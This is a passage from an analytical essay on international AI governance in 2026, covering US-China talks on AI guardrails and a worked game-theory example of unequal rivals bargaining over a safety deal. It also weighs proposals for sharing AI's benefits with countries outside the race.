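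Anthropic's postponement of pre-training until at least January counts for more than a signed pledge, because the company loses time by waiting. But rivals don't have to respond, and Anthropic can resume whenever it likes.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The American and Chinese governments have no authority above them, yet they reached several understandings about AI in 2026. Shared fear seems to have started the process. After Anthropic warned that its Mythos model could create cyber risks around the world, American officials said they would explore a regular channel of communication with China. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump spoke only of "standard guardrails" after the May summit in Beijing. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) left open whether either side could trust the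 other to respect any rules.

In September the U.S. and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the talks held that week as the countries' first AI dialogue. But Lu and Cai record one between the governments in May 2024, which followed an understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor. Roytburg's omission of such a recent dialogue suggests that it had done little to bind either government. Lu and Cai wrote in October 2025 that cooperation between the two governments had become extremely hard to achieve. Less than a year later the governments were cooperating, though hardly because they had learned to trust each other.

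The United States and China announced their agreement in different words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council of an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the American term. The difference is trivial in itself, but it leaves no single wording to appeal to in a dispute. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line.

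The channel could still be useful without enforcement, because it deals with false alarms. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. He argued that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Both would lose from a conflict that neither intended, so each has a reason to answer the other's call. But a government that *had* ordered the attack would also use the channel to deny it.

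In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the leaders' understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, but VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks includes it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also haven't settled which operations count as major, or how much a person has to do to count as involved.

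Bessent was partly right that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A general who loses control of an autonomous weapon may be its first victim, so each army has its own reason to keep people in charge, whatever the other does. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding is weakest where speed wins battles, because each side is then tempted to cut people out of decisions and to suspect that the other has already done so.

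A country can make such a promise more believable by binding itself. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American military, but Congress has not passed them, Frudd reports. Such a law would make cheating harder to hide, because American officials who broke it would have to deceive their own courts and legislators too, though China would have no right to enforce it. Chinese law would offer less reassurance, since China has no independent legislature to check its army.

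The rivalry continued alongside these talks. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. Chan thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If so, the cooperation depends on that lead and could end when it shrinks. Someone who followed Zhao would have considered the hostility first and asked how the chip rules would affect the talks.

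Trust did play some part, but it was personal trust between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Trump's term ends in January 2029, so their game has a known last round, which weakens cooperation. Because their understanding was never written down, a successor would not inherit it.

The two governments have done better with trade in goods. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* explains that by the May summit the United States had eased some controls on chips, and China had suspended its export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, until November 2026. They later extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The truce can survive a good deal of ill will because factories notice quickly when shipments stop, and either government can stop them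 again. Skipping an AI safety test doesn't interrupt shipments, and neither government has yet arranged a way to find out if the other skips one.

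## Whether requiring that everyone gain helps when rivals are unequal

Inspectors can only enforce an agreement to slow down if both sides are willing to sign it. The leader may fear losing its lead, and the laggard may fear that a pause will make its second place permanent. Confucian improvement, under which nobody gains unless everyone does, seems to protect the weaker side.

### A race between unequal rivals

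In this example, which uses invented numbers, a leader and a laggard are racing to build powerful AI, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning. Winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 2, since even the loser gets some benefit from the technology. Racing carries a 30% risk of disaster, which is worth 0 to both. The leader's expected payoff is 0.7 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 5.88, and the laggard's is 0.7 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 2.52.

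If the two develop AI carefully and jointly, the risk falls to 5%. They still have a total of 12 to divide if there is no disaster, so the expected total rises from 8.4 to 11.4. Whether both sides benefit depends on the terms. Suppose the careful path locks in the lead, so that the leader gets 10 and the laggard gets 2 unless there is a disaster. The leader's expected gain is then 9.5 and the laggard's is 1.9. The laggard expects more from racing, so it refuses, and the leader's expected gain is only 5.88.

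Now suppose they agree to share the 12. The leader gains if its share is above 5.88/0.95, or about 6.19. The laggard gains if its share is above 2.52/0.95, or about 2.65, which leaves the leader less than about 9.35. So both gain if the leader's share is between about 6.19 and 9.35.

The rivals can also share the chances of winning instead of the winnings. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint pause leaves the two countries unequal, and the front-runner still wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of about 1.4σ. If the odds in the example stay at 80% on the careful path, the leader expects 7.98 and the laggard 3.42, so both gain without either paying the other.

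*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes an arrangement that is more demanding for the leader. The leading firm races until it is a chosen distance ahead of a safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower never has to pause. If the follower in the example always caught up completely, each firm would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 5.7. The leader would refuse, because it expects slightly more, 5.88, from racing. It would accept a careful path only if its chance of winning were at least 52%, and the follower would accept one only if the leader's chance were at most 92%.

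| Path | Leader expects | Laggard expects | Do both gain compared with racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.88 | 2.52 | |
| Careful, lead locked in | 9.5 | 1.9 | No, the laggard loses |
| Careful, leader keeps its 80% chance | 7.98 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Careful, equal chances | 5.7 | 5.7 | No, the leader loses |
| Careful, Nash bargaining solution | 7.38 | 4.02 | Yes |

### Choosing a division

The locked-in lead is not a Confucian improvement, but it is not a Pareto improvement either, because the laggard would lose 0.62. Among divisions that leave neither side worse off, the two standards differ only when one side gains nothing, which Pareto improvement allows and Confucian improvement does not. If the leader took 9.3 of the 12, it would get more than 98% of the gain from cooperating, and the change would still count as a Confucian improvement.

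To choose a division, the rivals need a theory of bargaining. The best known is the mathematician John Nash's, from 1950. Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable bargain. It should leave no possible joint gain unused. It should give the same to two players in identical positions. It should not depend on the units in which a player measures payoffs, or on whether options that the players would not have chosen anyway are removed. The only rule that meets all four is to pick the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get without a deal. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*.

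If *x* is the leader's share of the 12, the product is

(0.95*x* − 5.88) × (0.95(12 − *x*) − 2.52)

The two gains always add up to 3, so their product is largest when each is 1.5. The leader then gets about 7.77 of the 12 and the laggard about 4.23.

This answer is definite but not obviously fair, because each side's result depends on how well it would do in the race. If the leader raised its chance of winning from 80% to 90% before the talks, its expected result under the solution would rise from 7.38 to 7.94. The laggard can improve its terms by making the race more dangerous. If the risk of disaster from racing were 50%, racing would be worth 4.2 to the leader and 1.8 to the laggard, and the solution would give the laggard 4.5 instead of 4.02. Rivals who expect to bargain this way therefore have a reason to raise their chances of winning or make the race more dangerous before the talks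 begin.

Relational rationality is more useful here than Confucian improvement because it would have both sides avoid threats that make them enemies. Hostility also makes agreement harder to reach. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. If ψ is 1, any gain in one country's security is an equal loss in the other's, so no change in their capabilities can make both more secure.

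In the worked example, the range of shares for the leader that both sides prefer to racing similarly shrinks, from 6.19–9.35 to 7.24–8.29, if each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. If each side subtracts all of the other's payoff, no division is acceptable to both. Rivals who reduce their hostility first therefore have more ways to make everyone better off, which is a good reason to adopt Zhao's two principles together.

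### When one side can dominate

Gosepath warned in Berlin that a member strong enough to dominate the others would rationally keep doing so, and his warning also applies to a deal between unequal rivals. As Zhao and colleagues record, he added that an effective ideology could make the arrangement look justified, while those who submit receive small benefits. Everyone might then be better off than before, but Gosepath thought it would be hard to call this a satisfactory improvement for all.

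The example supports him, because terms that are worse for the laggard can meet Zhao's standard as the laggard gets weaker. When the leader's chance of winning is 80%, the laggard refuses to lock in the leader's lead. At 95%, racing is worth only 1.68 to the laggard and the locked-in lead is worth 1.9, so the same terms are a Confucian improvement. The change happens once the leader's chance passes about 91%.

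Zhao replied that morality exists only where everyone is weak, and he agreed with Nietzsche that only the weak need it. He called this shared weakness "ontological luck" (存在论运气), which had allowed people to develop civilisation, and reason in particular, to resist tyranny. Hobbes started from a similar fact, that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining forces with others.

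This reply explains why domination has had limits so far, but it gives no reason for restraint to someone who has escaped those limits, as AI might allow. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to obey, and machines could take over their jobs. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, who teaches international relations at Renmin University of China, predicts that AI will divide humanity into people who control it and people whom it controls. He expects the controllers to be healthy, rational and long-lived, and the others to be poor, sick and living in a carefully designed illusion. This is an extreme version of the ideology that worried Gosepath. Di's prediction is speculative, but on Zhao's premise the controllers in such a world would not need morality, and the people under them would have lost their protection.

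Zhao could say that even the strongest country is weak against AI. In the example, the leader wants a deal because the race could end in disaster for the leader too. If racing and cooperating both carried a 5% risk, the expected total would be 11.4 either way, and cooperating would produce no extra gain to share. Rivals of unequal strength can therefore reach a safety agreement as long as all of them are exposed to the danger.

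That exposure ends if the leader builds a powerful system that it can control. The leader then has little reason to hand over the laggard's 4.23, and no formula for dividing the gains can enforce the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as a related open question what recourse others would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements. A laggard that foresaw this problem would ask for things it could keep, such as its own data centres or a share of control over the project, and would put less value on a promise of later gains.

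### Countries outside the race

Most countries are neither leaders nor laggards in this sense, because they are not trying to build the most powerful AI. Zhao's theory clearly counts them among "everyone". He told Neuhäuser that tianxia, if it ever came about, would have to be a world that all people owned together and nobody could take for themselves.

A deal between the racers could help other countries, even if it gives them nothing, by lowering the risk of disaster. Suppose a country outside the race gets benefits from AI worth 2 if there is no disaster and 0 if there is one. It expects 1.4 while the rivals race and 1.9 if they are careful. But the deal might reduce what the country receives. If its benefits fall from 2 to 1, it expects only 0.95, less than during the race. With these risks, it gains from the deal only if it keeps more than about 74% of its benefits.

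Such a loss is plausible, because rivals try to win over other countries while they compete. Di advises China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI early, "even at a loss if necessary". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduces the English translation, thinks the competition may be decided in these countries, and notes that the American government has also moved towards spreading its own AI abroad. A government that gets cheap AI because two powers are competing for its business could pay more once they stopped.

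Cooperation between developers can also put outsiders in more danger. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives the chance that a system is safe after τ years of safety research as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed at which researchers learn. With λ at 0.5 a year, cutting the research from four years to two lowers that chance from 86% to 63%. If cooperation speeds up development and the developers pay nothing for the extra danger, total expected damage rises. The paper proposes a fee, following the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for taxing activities that harm other people. Without something like it, an agreement between two companies would pass Zhao's test only if the test ignored everyone else.

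### Plans to share the benefits

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give other countries a share of the benefits of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of ideas for a treaty, describes access to AI resources and technology as an incentive for countries that are not at the frontier to sign. It also cites a suggestion that the leading countries might welcome this, since it could enlarge their markets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers sharing benefits under an agreement to stop dangerous AI development, and says there would probably be benefits to share even if nobody made AI more capable. It contrasts this with a world in which the United States runs a national project and shares benefits to placate others. Gosepath's objection applies to that second arrangement, because the dominant country decides what the others receive and can use that power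 to stay dominant.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds, run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, to pay for research, infrastructure and public data in developing countries. Because technologically advanced countries dominate AI governance, it also calls for fair and transparent decision-making, modeled on the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. This second proposal matters as much as the funding, since a country with a say in the rules is harder to persuade to accept a small gain.

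China's government has made the most concrete offers among these plans. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good". Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A free model that anyone can download nearly fits that definition, but the chips and electricity needed to run it do not.

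On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must not create a "new historical injustice". According to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised to set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groupings, such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to bring MAZU, an AI weather-warning system, into use in 30 countries. The day before, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

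Warwick Powell, a columnist for the Chinese news site Guancha, defends these offers as a fairer deal for poorer countries. In *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, he argues that American companies lock customers into expensive systems they do not control, while open Chinese models can be adapted to local needs. This is advocacy, but a country that runs a model on its own computers is more independent than one that rents access to it. Di, however, recommends cheap, open AI in his essay as a way to build Chinese influence, so the worry that these offers serve China's interests is also reasonable. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, describes Xi's vision as AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Critics of tianxia similarly suspect that it would serve Chinese power.

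In the ministry's account, Xi did not present the offers as Confucian improvement, so judging them by that standard is a reconstruction. China's motives do not count against the offers, because the standard concerns only who gains. The countries that receive training or storm warnings presumably gain, and China gains customers and goodwill. But the standard requires that everyone gain, including the American companies that lose those customers, so a gift that is also a move in the race fails the test.

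The offers are also small. If China spread the 5,000 places evenly over 130 developing countries, each would get about 38, or fewer than eight a year. Even with a large gift, a country could end up worse off if AI did enough damage to its economy. Di expects AI to destroy jobs without creating many new ones. If he is right, a few dozen trained specialists would not make up for the loss of a country's main source of work.

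WAICO does not include everyone either. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed* does not include the United States, India or any member of the European Union. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the launch, said that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi compared the 21 member economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum to passengers in the same boat, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. But Trump rejected global regulation there, and the United States, which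 leads the race, is staying out of the arrangements meant to spread the benefits of AI.

Zhao would not want sharing to consist of handouts. He told Neuhäuser that too many free lunches spoil people and that labour deserves respect. He also distinguished the reciprocal gifts of village life from charity. Training suits this view better than cash. Zhao hoped that Confucian improvement would lead to a fairer distribution, though he did not expect incomes to become equal across the world in the foreseeable future.

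His standard does require one person's gain to bring about everyone else's, and the offers fall furthest short of this requirement. Xinhua puts China's core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about 175 billion dollars) in 2025. If that figure doubled, China would still owe the same 5,000 places and the same weather system for 30 countries. A windfall clause comes closer, because other people would receive more as a developer's profit grew. A fund that took a fixed percentage of every AI company's profits would come closer still, since the companies and the recipients would gain or lose together. But it would do little for a company whose profits fell because a rival had built a better model.
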